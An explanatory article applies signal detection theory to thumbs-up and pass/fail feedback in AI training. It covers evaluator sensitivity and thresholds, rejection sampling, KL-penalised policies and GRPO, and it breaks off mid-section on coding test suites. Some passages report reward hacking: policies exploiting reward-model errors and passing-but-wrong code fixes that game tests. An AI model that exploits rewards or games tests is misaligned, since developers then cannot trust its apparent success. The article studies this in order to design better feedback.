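# What approve-or-reject feedback loses, and how evaluators' thresholds shape trained AI behaviour

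## Approval as a noisy judgment with a threshold

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is an approval, a yes-or-no verdict in favour of a single output. AI developers train models on large numbers of these verdicts. The evaluator who gives the verdict can be a person, a suite of software tests, or another AI model that marks answers correct or incorrect. A person's thumbs-up does not record how good the answer was, how sure the person felt, or how good an answer had to be for that person to approve it. Signal detection theory, a mathematical model of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, treats the verdict as the result of comparing a noisy impression of quality with a threshold. The theory distinguishes between how well an evaluator tells good outputs from bad and how readily the evaluator approves, whereas a count of approvals mixes the two.

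### How verdicts train a model

A language model's policy is its set of tendencies, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines as a probability distribution over the outputs it could give to a prompt. Training shifts those probabilities. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the cycle behind ChatGPT: the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The rating is the reward, a single number. It can be the verdict itself, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, but nobody can click on every output that training generates. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a second model that learns from human verdicts to predict them, and use its score as the reward. Reward models make mistakes, and *Deep Reinforcement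 Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may exploit those mistakes if training maximises the score alone. The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and is zero when the two are identical. Developers choose β, and the larger it is, the closer the policy stays to the starting model and the less it can change to increase reward.

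In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model on a million chatbot messages, some of which users had marked with a one-click "Love" reaction, to predict the probability of that reaction. They then trained versions of a chatbot on this prediction alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying the weight on the prediction and applying a KL penalty throughout. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight drew 28% more Love reactions than the version with none. Its average score from the helpfulness reward model fell. Both results are consistent with a reward model that had learned to predict clicks. Such a model reproduces the standard users applied when clicking, including how hard they were to please.

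Other developers rely less on approvals. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a similar predictor of thumbs-up reactions for Meta's social chat characters, but used it only to select training examples. Their main reward came from annotators' comparisons of responses, because user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

### Two bell curves and a threshold

The idea that a judgment is a noisy measurement comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensations. In 1860, Gustav Fechner proposed that the felt heaviness of a weight varies from one lift to the next, so a person can misjudge which of two weights is heavier without guessing, because the lighter one felt heavier on that occasion. In the early 1950s, engineers studying signals in noisy communication channels developed the mathematics for yes-or-no judgments, and psychologists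 soon applied it to vision. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* illustrates it with a walker on a foggy night who hears what may be footsteps. The walker combines the sounds and vague outlines into one number, the strength of the evidence that someone is there. That number is higher on average when someone is there, but it varies, so the walker has to decide how high it must be before concluding that someone is there.

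An evaluator who judges an AI model's outputs is in the walker's position. Suppose every output is either good or bad, and each leaves an impression of quality that can be written as a single number. Impressions of bad outputs follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Impressions of good outputs follow a curve of the same shape centred further to the right. The distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′ (read "d prime"). At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the evaluator cannot tell good outputs from bad, while at d′ = 3 the curves hardly overlap.

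The evaluator approves whenever the impression exceeds the threshold, k. A stricter evaluator has a higher threshold and approves less often. Because the curves overlap, no threshold avoids all errors, and each verdict has one of four outcomes.

| | Evaluator approves | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good output | true approval (rate H) | false rejection (rate 1 − H) |
| Bad output | false approval (rate F) | true rejection (rate 1 − F) |

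H is the share of good outputs that win approval and F the share of bad outputs that do. Both are areas under a bell curve to the right of k. The function Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of any point, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. Since the curve is symmetric, the two rates are

H = Φ(d′ − k) and F = Φ(−k).

The function z runs the other way, from an area to the point that cuts it off: z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Applying z to both rates gives z(H) = d′ − k and z(F) = −k, and subtracting one from the other leaves

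d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The threshold itself is k = −z(F). Because k counts from the centre of the bad curve, comparing evaluators of different sensitivity calls for a measure that counts from the midpoint between the curves:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] = k − d′/2.

A positive c is strict, a negative c is lenient, and at zero the evaluator makes the same proportion of errors on good outputs as on bad ones. (Some authors, Landy among them, write c for the threshold that appears here as k.)

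In Landy's numerical example, an observer answers yes on 47 of 60 trials with a signal and on 21 of 60 without one. If we treat these answers as approvals of good and bad outputs, H = 0.783 and F = 0.35, so d′ = 0.784 + 0.385 = 1.169 and k = 0.385. The value of c is about −0.20, which means the evaluator is slightly lenient. The calculation fails if the evaluator approves every good output or no bad ones, because z is infinite at 1 and at 0. A common fix is to add half a trial to each of the four counts.

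### Same accuracy, different thresholds

The separation between sensitivity and threshold is clear in language models. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the same formulas for d′ and c to study how models decide whether a request needs a software tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have balanced accuracies (averages over the two kinds of request) of 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool, even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most requests, including many where it shouldn't. Their similar accuracies hide the fact that gemma-2-9b needs to call the tool more often and Phi-3.5-mini less often.

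The same team also moved the threshold by adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activations. In a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, this lowered c from +0.39 to −0.13 and raised the share of requests that led to a tool call from 37% to 55%, while accuracy fell by about three points. When they trained four models to each imitate an altered copy of itself, the threshold shifted with no significant change in sensitivity.

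Written instructions have a similar effect. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) examines how standing instructions affect the behaviour of 13 models. The type of instruction explained more of the variation in response bias (c) than in discriminability (d′). Its partial eta squared, a measure of the share of variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, was 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d′.

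Models that act as evaluators differ in the same way. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten models 600 questions, each with a candidate answer and the verified answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct. Across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. The share of errors that were false approvals fell from 81.3% with a minimal prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one. That share is only a rough guide to k, because it also depends on how many candidate answers were wrong, and because most of the reference labels came from the judges' own majority verdict. Still, the longer prompt made nine of the ten models stricter and barely changed their accuracy.

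### The ROC curve and Youden's J

A graph with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1, shows the trade-off. An evaluator whose threshold is too high for any output to meet is at the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the evaluator approves more good and bad outputs, and the point moves up and to the right until it reaches the top right corner, where the evaluator approves everything. The path it follows is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. With no sensitivity, the curve is a straight diagonal. As d′ grows, it bows further towards the top left corner, where the evaluator would approve every good output and no bad one. So d′ determines which curve an evaluator is on, and k determines its position along that curve.

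The height of a point above the diagonal is Youden's J:

J = H − F.

W. J. Youden proposed J for medical tests in 1950, though C. S. Peirce had published the formula in 1884. A J of 1 means that every verdict is correct, and a J of 0 means that approval is unrelated to quality. If an approval in training earns a reward of 1 and a rejection earns 0, good outputs earn H on average and bad ones earn F, so J is how much more reward a good output earns on average than a bad one.

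J depends on the threshold as well as on sensitivity. For a given d′, it peaks where the two bell curves cross, at k = d′/2, and shrinks towards zero as the evaluator approves nearly everything or nearly nothing. A perceptive evaluator with an extreme threshold can therefore produce verdicts that carry almost no information. The area under the whole ROC curve does not depend on the threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn good output leaves a stronger impression than a randomly drawn bad one, which is about 86% at d′ = 1.5. Pairwise comparisons, in which the evaluator judges which of two outputs is better, also avoid the threshold because they compare the two impressions with each other.

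### Where the threshold should be

The best threshold depends on the base rate of faults, b, which is the share of all judged outputs that are bad, and on the payoffs, which are what each kind of right or wrong decision gains or costs the one who decides. Let a false approval cost C_A and a false rejection cost C_R, each in comparison with the correct decision. An evaluator who has received an impression x should approve if the expected cost of approving is lower:

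P(bad given x) × C_A < P(good given x) × C_R.

Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into the heights of the two bell curves at x, each weighted by how common that kind of output is. The evaluator should then approve when the likelihood ratio, the height of the good curve at x divided by the height of the bad curve, exceeds

B = [b / (1 − b)] × [C_A / C_R].

B is the odds of bad to good outputs times the relative cost of a false approval. For two normal curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at x is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to B and taking logarithms gives d′x − d′²/2 = ln(B), and so the best threshold is

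k* = d′/2 + ln(B)/d′.

Suppose an evaluator with d′ = 1.5 sees equal numbers of good and bad outputs. If both errors are equally bad, B is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the best threshold is the midpoint, k* = 0.75. The evaluator then approves about 77% of the good outputs (H) and 23% of the bad (F). If a false approval is nine times as bad as a false rejection, as it might be for software that controls a medical device, B is 9 and its logarithm is about 2.20. The best threshold rises to k* = 0.75 + 2.20/1.5, or about 2.21, and the evaluator approves about 24% of the good outputs and 1.3% of the bad.

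The strict evaluator rejects three good outputs in four, and is right to do so when false approvals do much more harm than false rejections. If a false rejection counts as one unit of loss and a false approval as nine, the midpoint threshold loses about 113 units over 100 outputs and the strict one about 44. Rejecting everything would lose 50, so at these stakes an evaluator of this sensitivity does only slightly better than one who never approves. Greater sensitivity would help the strict evaluator far more than any adjustment of the threshold. At d′ = 3 the best threshold is almost unchanged, at about 2.23, but the evaluator now approves 78% of the good outputs and still only 1.3% of the bad.

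B is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and base rates and payoffs therefore shift the best threshold independently. If only one output in ten is bad, the odds of bad to good are one to nine, which cancels a ninefold penalty for false approval and returns the threshold to 0.75. The best threshold is thus more lenient when faults are rare and stricter when they are more harmful. The formula describes what an ideal evaluator would do with full knowledge of the base rates and payoffs. Landy reports that people typically move their thresholds in the right direction when either changes, but not as far as the formula prescribes.

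The payoffs in the formula are also the evaluator's own. A user who clicks thumbs-up on a wrong answer may never suffer from the mistake, and a threshold that works well for screening outputs may not work well for training. In the example, moving from the midpoint to the strict threshold cuts J from 0.55 to 0.22, so good outputs keep less than half of their average reward advantage.

### What the model assumes

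The model combines everything an evaluator notices into one dimension of quality, but real approvals often depend on other things too. Han and colleagues observed that Love reactions cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often give one to end a chat on a warm note. Their reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since users rarely react warmly to a refusal. An evaluator who responds mostly to warmth may distinguish warm answers from cold ones very well and still have a d′ near zero for correctness.

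Equal widths for the two bell curves are also an assumption made for convenience. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes the alternative, in which the signal distribution (here the good outputs) is wider than the noise distribution. When z(H) is plotted against z(F), equal widths produce a straight line with a slope of 1, and a wider good curve lowers the slope. Testing whether the widths are equal takes several points on the ROC curve, but one pair of approval rates supplies only one. Graded ratings, which use a scale of more than two points, supply more. A five-point scale can be cut in four places, and each cut acts as a threshold. Unequal widths also complicate the best rule for approving outputs. If good outputs vary more than bad ones, the two curves cross twice, and a very weak impression can be more likely to come from a good output than from a bad one. The ideal evaluator would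 then approve both the outputs that look excellent and those that look extraordinarily poor, but it is hard to imagine a human reviewer following that policy.

Finally, the model holds the threshold k fixed, but real evaluators' thresholds move. k also reflects more than a considered view of the stakes, because any tendency that favours one answer shifts it. Dong and colleagues reworded their questions so that "No" meant go ahead, and found that in four of 16 models an apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "No". When people give feedback by clicking, the effort of clicking also shifts k. Only about 0.1% of messages in the Meta study received a Love reaction, but that is little reason to think users disliked the rest.

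### What an approval rate leaves open

Developers often track the overall share of outputs that win approval. In the terms of the model it is

approval rate = (1 − b) × H + b × F,

a single number that depends on three unknowns: the base rate of faults, the evaluator's sensitivity and the threshold. Take again the evaluator with d′ = 1.5 and k = 0.75, who approves 50% of a batch that is half bad. If the outputs improve until only 30% are bad, the approval rate rises to 61%. It rises to the same 61% if the outputs do not change at all and the threshold slips from 0.75 to 0.38. An approval rate alone cannot distinguish better outputs from a more lenient evaluator. Separating them requires some outputs whose quality is known independently, so that H and F can be counted apart.

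Results from other fields can be misread as their opposite because the terms differ. In research on airport security or mammography, the observer says yes on seeing a fault, such as a weapon or a tumour. A "hit" is therefore a true rejection, a "miss" is a false approval, and a "false alarm" is a false rejection. The value of d′ is the same under either description, but c changes sign. A "conservative" baggage screener needs strong evidence before reporting a weapon, so they let most bags through and are a lenient evaluator. Landy writes that the rarity of weapons favours a conservative criterion and the harm from missing one favours a liberal criterion. In terms of approval, this means that rare faults call for leniency and harmful faults call for strictness, as the two factors in B imply.

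## One evaluator at three thresholds: a worked example

Suppose an evaluator has a sensitivity of d′ = 1.5 and only the threshold changes. At a threshold of k = 0.75, midway between the two bell curves, the evaluator is neutral. Raising the threshold by one unit, to 1.75, makes the evaluator strict, and lowering it by one unit, to −0.25, makes it lenient. The figures for this evaluator are calculated from the model, not measured in an experiment.

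| | Strict (k = 1.75) | Neutral (k = 0.75) | Lenient (k = −0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True approval rate, H | 40% | 77% | 96% |
| False approval rate, F | 4% | 23% | 60% |
| Youden's J | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| An approval multiplies the odds that the output is good by | 10.0 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| A rejection divides those odds by | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.0 |

The strict and lenient evaluators are mirror images with the same J, but the strict evaluator's approval is much stronger evidence that an output is good. By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies the odds that an output is good by H/F. If half of all outputs are bad, the odds start at 1 to 1. A strict approval raises them to 10 to 1, or a 91% chance that the output is good. A lenient approval raises the chance to only 62%.

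The reverse is true for rejections. An output that the lenient evaluator rejects has a 91% chance of being bad, while one that the strict evaluator rejects still has a 38% chance of being good. Which evaluator is more useful therefore depends on whether training uses approvals, rejections or both.

### Retraining on approved outputs

One simple way to train on verdicts uses only the approvals. The model generates outputs, the evaluator approves some of them, and the developers retrain the model on those and repeat the cycle. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that this method, known as rejection sampling, is a form of gradient ascent on the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer. Their analysis takes the labels as given. If a fallible evaluator supplies the labels, training raises the probability of approval instead.

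Suppose that the retrained model gives good and bad outputs in the same proportions as its training data. Of all the outputs in a round, a share b × F is bad and wins approval, and a share (1 − b) × H is good and wins approval. Dividing one by the other gives the rule for a single round:

new odds of bad to good = old odds × F/H.

Starting from a model whose outputs are half bad, three rounds have these effects:

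| | Strict | Neutral | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs after one round | 9.1% | 22.7% | 38.4% |
| After two rounds | 1.0% | 7.9% | 28.0% |
| After three rounds | 0.1% | 2.5% | 19.5% |
| Outputs approved in round one | 22% | 50% | 78% |
| Outputs to judge over three rounds, to keep 1,000 in each | 9,760 | 4,910 | 3,670 |

The strict evaluator reduces the model's share of bad outputs fastest, but it rejects 78% of the first batch, including 60% of the good outputs. With the neutral evaluator, the developers could run six rounds instead of three and end with a slightly cleaner model, with 0.06% bad outputs. They would judge about 8,820 outputs in total, fewer than with the strict evaluator, but retrain the model twice as many times. The choice between the two depends on whether the developers need to limit judging or retraining. The lenient evaluator needs more of both to reach a very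 low fault rate, taking 15 rounds and about 16,400 judgments to get below 0.1%.

Strictness has another drawback when prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose that only one output in ten is good on a hard prompt, and the model makes eight attempts at it. The strict evaluator approves none of the eight on 53% of such prompts, compared with 7% for the neutral evaluator and almost none for the lenient one. In the procedure that Davis and Recht describe, a prompt with no approved answer contributes nothing to that step of training. A strict evaluator can therefore leave the model learning mostly from prompts it already handles well. But few of the outputs that the other two approve on hard prompts are good: 27% for the neutral evaluator and 15% for the lenient one, compared with 53% for the strict one. No threshold helps if the model never produces a good output, because filtering only changes the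 proportions of the outputs the model already produces.

The ratio F/H also appears in a more formal analysis. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, study a generator that labels examples as belonging to one of two classes and gets a share p of the labels wrong. A verifier keeps a share φ of the correct labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones, which correspond to H and F. A simple classifier then trains on what remains. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfectly accurate if p is below

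1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and learns the exact opposite of the true labels if p is above it. This breakdown point is the error rate at which the surviving wrong labels equal the surviving correct ones. For the three evaluators here it is 91% (strict), 77% (neutral) and 62% (lenient).

This result is much more optimistic than the table of three rounds, since one round of filtering is enough for perfect accuracy. The results differ because the F/H rule assumes a model that copies the mix of outputs in its data, whereas the classifier of Feng and colleagues fits one simple boundary to all the examples, so scattered errors cancel out. A language model probably falls between these two cases, depending on how far its mistakes follow a pattern it can learn.

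Experiments by Feng and colleagues also suggest that selection can matter more than generation. They trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of matrices and had it produce 50 candidate answers to each problem. At a tolerance of 1%, at least one candidate was correct on 60.4% of problems, but the candidate the model gave the highest probability was correct on only 19.2%. In a second experiment, the language model Llama-2 wrote news summaries. Using the stronger Llama-3 to select among them gave worse results than using Llama-2 itself, so general ability is a poor guide to how well a model separates good outputs from bad ones.

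### Mistakes that repeat from round to round

The F/H rule treats every verdict as a fresh draw from the bell curves, so a bad output that is approved in one round is as likely to be caught in the next as any other bad output. That is reasonable if mistakes come from haste or distraction, but wrong if the evaluator consistently misses the same kind of error.

In the extreme case, the neutral evaluator still approves 23% of bad outputs, but it always approves the same kinds and always rejects the others. It also always approves the same kinds of good output. The first round cuts the share of bad outputs from 50% to 22.7%, as before. Every remaining output is of a kind the evaluator approves, so the approval rate is then 100% and further rounds change nothing. The share of bad outputs stays at 22.7%, whereas the F/H rule predicts 2.5% after three rounds. The share would stay at 9.1% with the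 strict evaluator and at 38.4% with the lenient one.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) separates these two problems in a model of repeated retraining. Its verifier accepts data that fit a certain range of beliefs about the truth. The verifier's bias is the distance between the centre of that range and the truth, and its selectivity is how narrow the range is. Bias resembles an evaluator's blind spot and selectivity resembles its threshold, and raising the threshold does not correct the blind spot.

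Small differences between kinds of output also compound over many rounds. If two outputs have approval probabilities a and b, n rounds of filtering multiply the ratio of their shares by (a/b)ⁿ. An output with a 96% chance of approval gains little on one with a 90% chance in a single round, but after 50 rounds its relative share has grown 25-fold. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves more generally that when a reward model determines which outputs survive, repeated retraining maximises the expected reward. That reward reflects the evaluator's approval, so quality improves only to the extent that the evaluator approves of better outputs.

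H and F may not stay constant either. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users whose preferences shift as they see more of a model's outputs. When all the training data come from outputs that users selected, whichever kind of output has an early advantage eventually takes over. But mixing in enough reference data from outside the loop leads to a single stable outcome that does not depend on the starting point. In the worked example, if the neutral evaluator's threshold slips from 0.75 to 0.375 in the second round and to 0 in the third, the final share of bad outputs is 6.0% instead of 2.5%.

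### How much of an impression one verdict keeps

Sorting outputs into good and bad hides the differences within each group. Suppose instead that quality is a continuous number, q, and that the evaluator's impression equals q plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The probability of approval is then

a(q) = Φ((q − k)/σ).

The output's quality is above the threshold by t = (q − k)/σ, measured in units of noise. The evaluator approves an output exactly at the threshold half the time. The probability of approval is 84% at t = 1, 97.7% at t = 2, and 99.997% at t = 4.

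How much does one verdict reveal about q? Statisticians answer such questions with Fisher information. If each observation carries information I, the best estimate from a large number n of observations has a variance of about 1/(n × I). The full impression, if the evaluator could report it as a number, would carry 1/σ². A yes-or-no verdict carries only a fraction of that:

share kept = φ(t)² / (Φ(t) × [1 − Φ(t)]),

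where φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t. At the threshold the share is 2/π, or about 64%. It drops as quality moves away from the threshold in either direction, because the verdict becomes predictable. The approval of an excellent output tells a developer little, and so does the rejection of a terrible one.

The table compares a verdict with a rating on a five-point scale. It also gives the number of judgments needed to estimate an output's quality with a standard error of a quarter of a noise unit, a precision that sixteen full impressions would achieve.

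| Distance of quality from the threshold, or from the middle of the scale | Share kept by a verdict | Verdicts needed | Share kept by a five-point rating | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 25 | 92% | 17 |
| 1 | 44% | 36 | 84% | 19 |
| 2 | 13% | 122 | 56% | 29 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 1,100 | 20% | 82 |

The ratings in the table assume that the four cuts between grades are in the best positions for an output in the middle of the scale, about 0.38 and 1.24 noise units on either side of it. A rating has a moderate advantage over approve-or-reject feedback when the output is near the threshold, and a large advantage when the output is far from it, because one of the rating's cuts is then usually closer to the output than the threshold is.

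The figure of 92% is a known result. In 1957 the statistician D. R. Cox studied how much information remains after dividing a bell curve into groups, measured as the variance of the group averages as a share of the original variance. Wu, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal binning of continuous traits*, apply this measure to the scores that inspectors give dairy cattle. They find that three, four and five well-placed groups keep 81%, 88% and 92%, where the groups have equal width except for the open-ended outer ones. Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, reached matching numbers while working on an engineering problem, converting a continuous signal into a few fixed levels. The squared error that remains is 36.3% of the variance with two levels and 8.0% with five, which leaves 63.7% and 92.0%. The numbers match because Cox's expected loss is proportional to the variance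 within groups, as Eubank (1982) notes in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation*, and this is the error that Max minimised. Fisher information for a rating has the same formula as Cox's measure when the scale is centred on the output's quality.

Five grades keep less than 92% if the cuts are badly placed. Wu and colleagues also calculate the result for cuts at one and three standard deviations on either side of the average, which leave almost nothing in the lowest and highest groups. The five groups then keep only 75%, which is less than three well-placed groups keep. A rating scale has the same problem if evaluators rarely use its ends.

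Much of the gain from a finer scale comes from adding a third option. Gelman and Park (2008) examine a related problem in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, where an analyst simplifies a continuous variable before using it to predict something else. For a normally distributed variable, a split into high and low keeps 63% of the efficiency of the full data. Adding a middle category raises this to 81%, which recovers about half the loss. For feedback on AI outputs, this suggests that a "so-so" button between thumbs-up and thumbs-down could help more than any later refinement of the scale, if people use all three buttons.

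Approvals also hide how much evaluators disagree. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) give the example of two public policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, that each have 60% approval. On a finer scale, the answers about abortion might cluster at the extremes and those about traffic near the centre. Approval rates cannot show this difference because, in the model, 60% approval means only that t is about 0.25, which fits both an output slightly above the threshold with little noise and an output well above it with a lot of noise.

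To test how much the finer scale helps, Kagrecha and colleagues asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, then converted the answers to coarser scales. They used the answers of a few people in one half of the group to predict the spread of opinion in the other half. With five-point answers, a trained model needed about 44% fewer people than a simple average to predict equally well. With yes-or-no answers, it needed about as many people as the simple average. The study concerned attitudes, not the quality of AI outputs, but the finding fits the calculation, because a better method of analysis can't recover detail that is missing from the answers.

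### A reward that levels off above the threshold

What a model learns from these verdicts depends on how training turns them into changes of policy. Under the drift penalty described earlier, with weight β, the best policy has an exact formula. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives output y, and r(y) the reward for that output. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)],

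with probabilities that sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β(ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0,

where λ is a constant that keeps the sum at 1. Solving for π(y) shows that the best policy is proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula as a starting point for a training method, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the derivation. The formula multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The change in the relative probability of two outputs therefore depends only on the difference between their rewards.

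Now let the reward be the probability of approval, and let β be 0.1. A good output earns H and a bad one earns F, so training multiplies the odds of good to bad by exp(J/β), which is about 37 for both the strict and the lenient evaluator and about 237 for the neutral one. If half of the model's outputs are bad before training, 2.6% are bad after training with the strict or lenient evaluator, and 0.4% with the neutral one. The strict evaluator loses the advantage it had in filtering because this method depends on J, the difference between H and F, and not on their ratio. The group-relative training common for coding models also depends on J. No threshold is therefore best for every training method, even when the evaluator's sensitivity stays the same.

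With continuous quality, the reward follows the S-shaped curve of Φ. It is steep near the threshold and almost flat far above or below it. Compare two outputs that differ by two noise units in quality:

- If one lies at t = −1 and the other at t = +1, their approval probabilities are 0.159 and 0.841. The difference, divided by β, is 6.83, and training multiplies the odds of the better output by about 920.
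- If one lies at t = +2 and the other at t = +4, the probabilities are 0.97725 and 0.99997. The odds of the better output grow by a factor of only 1.26.

The same improvement in quality is therefore reinforced strongly when it crosses the threshold and hardly at all when both outputs are already well above it. Once training has moved the model's outputs past the threshold, it does little to improve them further. The curve is equally flat at the bottom. A model whose outputs are all at t = −4 gains almost nothing by raising them to t = −2, so a very strict evaluator gives a weak model hardly any guidance.

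Both effects show up in the average quality of a whole policy. Suppose that the quality of the starting model's outputs follows a bell curve with mean 0 and a standard deviation of one noise unit, and keep β at 0.1. The best policy then depends on the threshold as follows:

| Threshold | Approval rate before training | Average quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 92% | 0.46 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.50 |
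| 2 | 8% | 2.66 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.19 |

A lenient threshold of −2 produces a small gain, since most outputs were already earning nearly the full reward. Raising the threshold to 2 produces a much larger gain, but at 4 the model hardly improves. Outputs good enough to win approval are so rare in the starting policy that the reward for them doesn't make up for the drift penalty. The table also makes the stricter thresholds look better than they would be in practice, because it gives the best possible policy and leaves out the difficulty of finding it. When only 8% of outputs win approval, training has to generate many failures for every success. A developer could start with a low threshold and raise it as the model improves.

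### Recovering degrees of quality from many verdicts

The flattening is not inevitable, because the evaluator's noise preserves some information about degree. An output at t = 4 wins approval slightly more often than one at t = 2. With enough verdicts on each, or with a reward model that pools verdicts on similar outputs, a developer can estimate both probabilities and then undo the compression. Applying the function z, also called the probit, to the approval probability gives

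z(a) = (q − k)/σ,

which is a straight line in quality. If this is the reward, a gap of two noise units has the same effect everywhere. With β = 1, for example, it multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, both across the threshold and far above it.

The logit, ln[a/(1 − a)], is a common alternative. It also keeps the reward from levelling off, but it overcorrects if the noise is normal. With β = 1, the gap from −1 to +1 multiplies the odds by 28, while the equal gap from +2 to +4 multiplies them by 735. The logit would be exact if the noise followed the logistic distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. The two kinds of noise are hard to tell apart near the threshold, and the surprising verdicts that would help distinguish them far from it are rare.

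Davis and Recht show that a small change to a popular training algorithm makes it maximise approximately the log-odds of success on each prompt. This similar-looking transformation changes how much weight training gives to hard and easy prompts, but it does not distinguish between two approved answers to the same prompt.

Recovering degrees this way takes a lot of data. A majority of five verdicts would put an output at t = −1 or t = +1 on the correct side of the threshold about 97% of the time. But an output at t = +2 would need about 130 verdicts for a 95% chance of even one rejection, and without rejections it looks the same as an output at t = +4. An evaluator comparing those two outputs once would prefer the better one about 92% of the time. Few developers collect 130 verdicts on one output, so in practice the estimate would depend on how well a reward model generalises.

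That reliance is risky because the probit magnifies errors at the top of the range. If a reward model overestimates an approval probability of 0.50 by one percentage point, the transformed reward rises by 0.025. The same error at 0.98 raises it by 0.27, about 11 times as much. Training would then favour outputs that the reward model overrates, which is the kind of exploitation the drift penalty is meant to limit. When the approval probability itself is the reward, an overrated output that already scores 0.98 can gain at most another 0.02, because a probability can't exceed 1. This levelling off limits the effect of overrating, so a developer who removes it needs a more accurate reward model.

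Disagreement between evaluators stretches the curve without any transformation. Suppose thresholds vary enough between evaluators that the combined spread of noise and thresholds is twice that of the noise alone. If the reward is the average approval probability and β is again 0.1, the push across the threshold falls from about 920-fold to 46-fold, and the push from +2 to +4 rises from 1.26-fold to 3.9-fold. A varied group of evaluators thus rewards improvement over a wider range than any one of its members would. A deterministic test suite, by contrast, returns the same verdict on the same program every time, so running it again adds nothing, and any two programs that pass earn the same reward even if one is much better.

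## Coding models trained on pass-or-fail tests that make mistakes

When a model learns to write code, the evaluator is usually a test suite, which runs each program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. In the simplest setup, a program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

A test suite with few tests approves programs that fail on inputs it doesn't cover, and one that requires a particular format rejects programs that work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one study, repeated attempts to exploit the tests produced a passing but wrong fix for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. According to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 hard tasks from the same benchmark and found that the tests for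 at least 59.4% of them reject correct solutions. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, since OpenAI looked only at hard tasks.

### Group-relative training step by step

Many developers train coding models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. One round has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, for example eight programs.
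2. The test suite gives each program a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose two of the eight pass.
3. The algorithm standardises the rewards: it subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each approved program scores +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. These scores are the advantages.
4. An update to the model makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

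An approval therefore counts for more when it is rare. If seven of the eight programs had passed, each approval would have had an advantage of only +0.38, and the single rejection −2.65. If all eight had passed or all had failed, every advantage would be zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, with 0-or-1 rewards, the strength of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, so it is greatest when half of the group passes.

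### How errors change the advantage

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens to these advantages when the evaluator makes random errors. Let p be the share of bad answers among all the model's answers to a prompt, which is the base rate of faults for that prompt. The overall share of approvals is then

q = (1 − p) × H + p × F = H − Jp.

A reward of 0 or 1 with average q has the standard deviation

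σ(p) = √[q(1 − q)].

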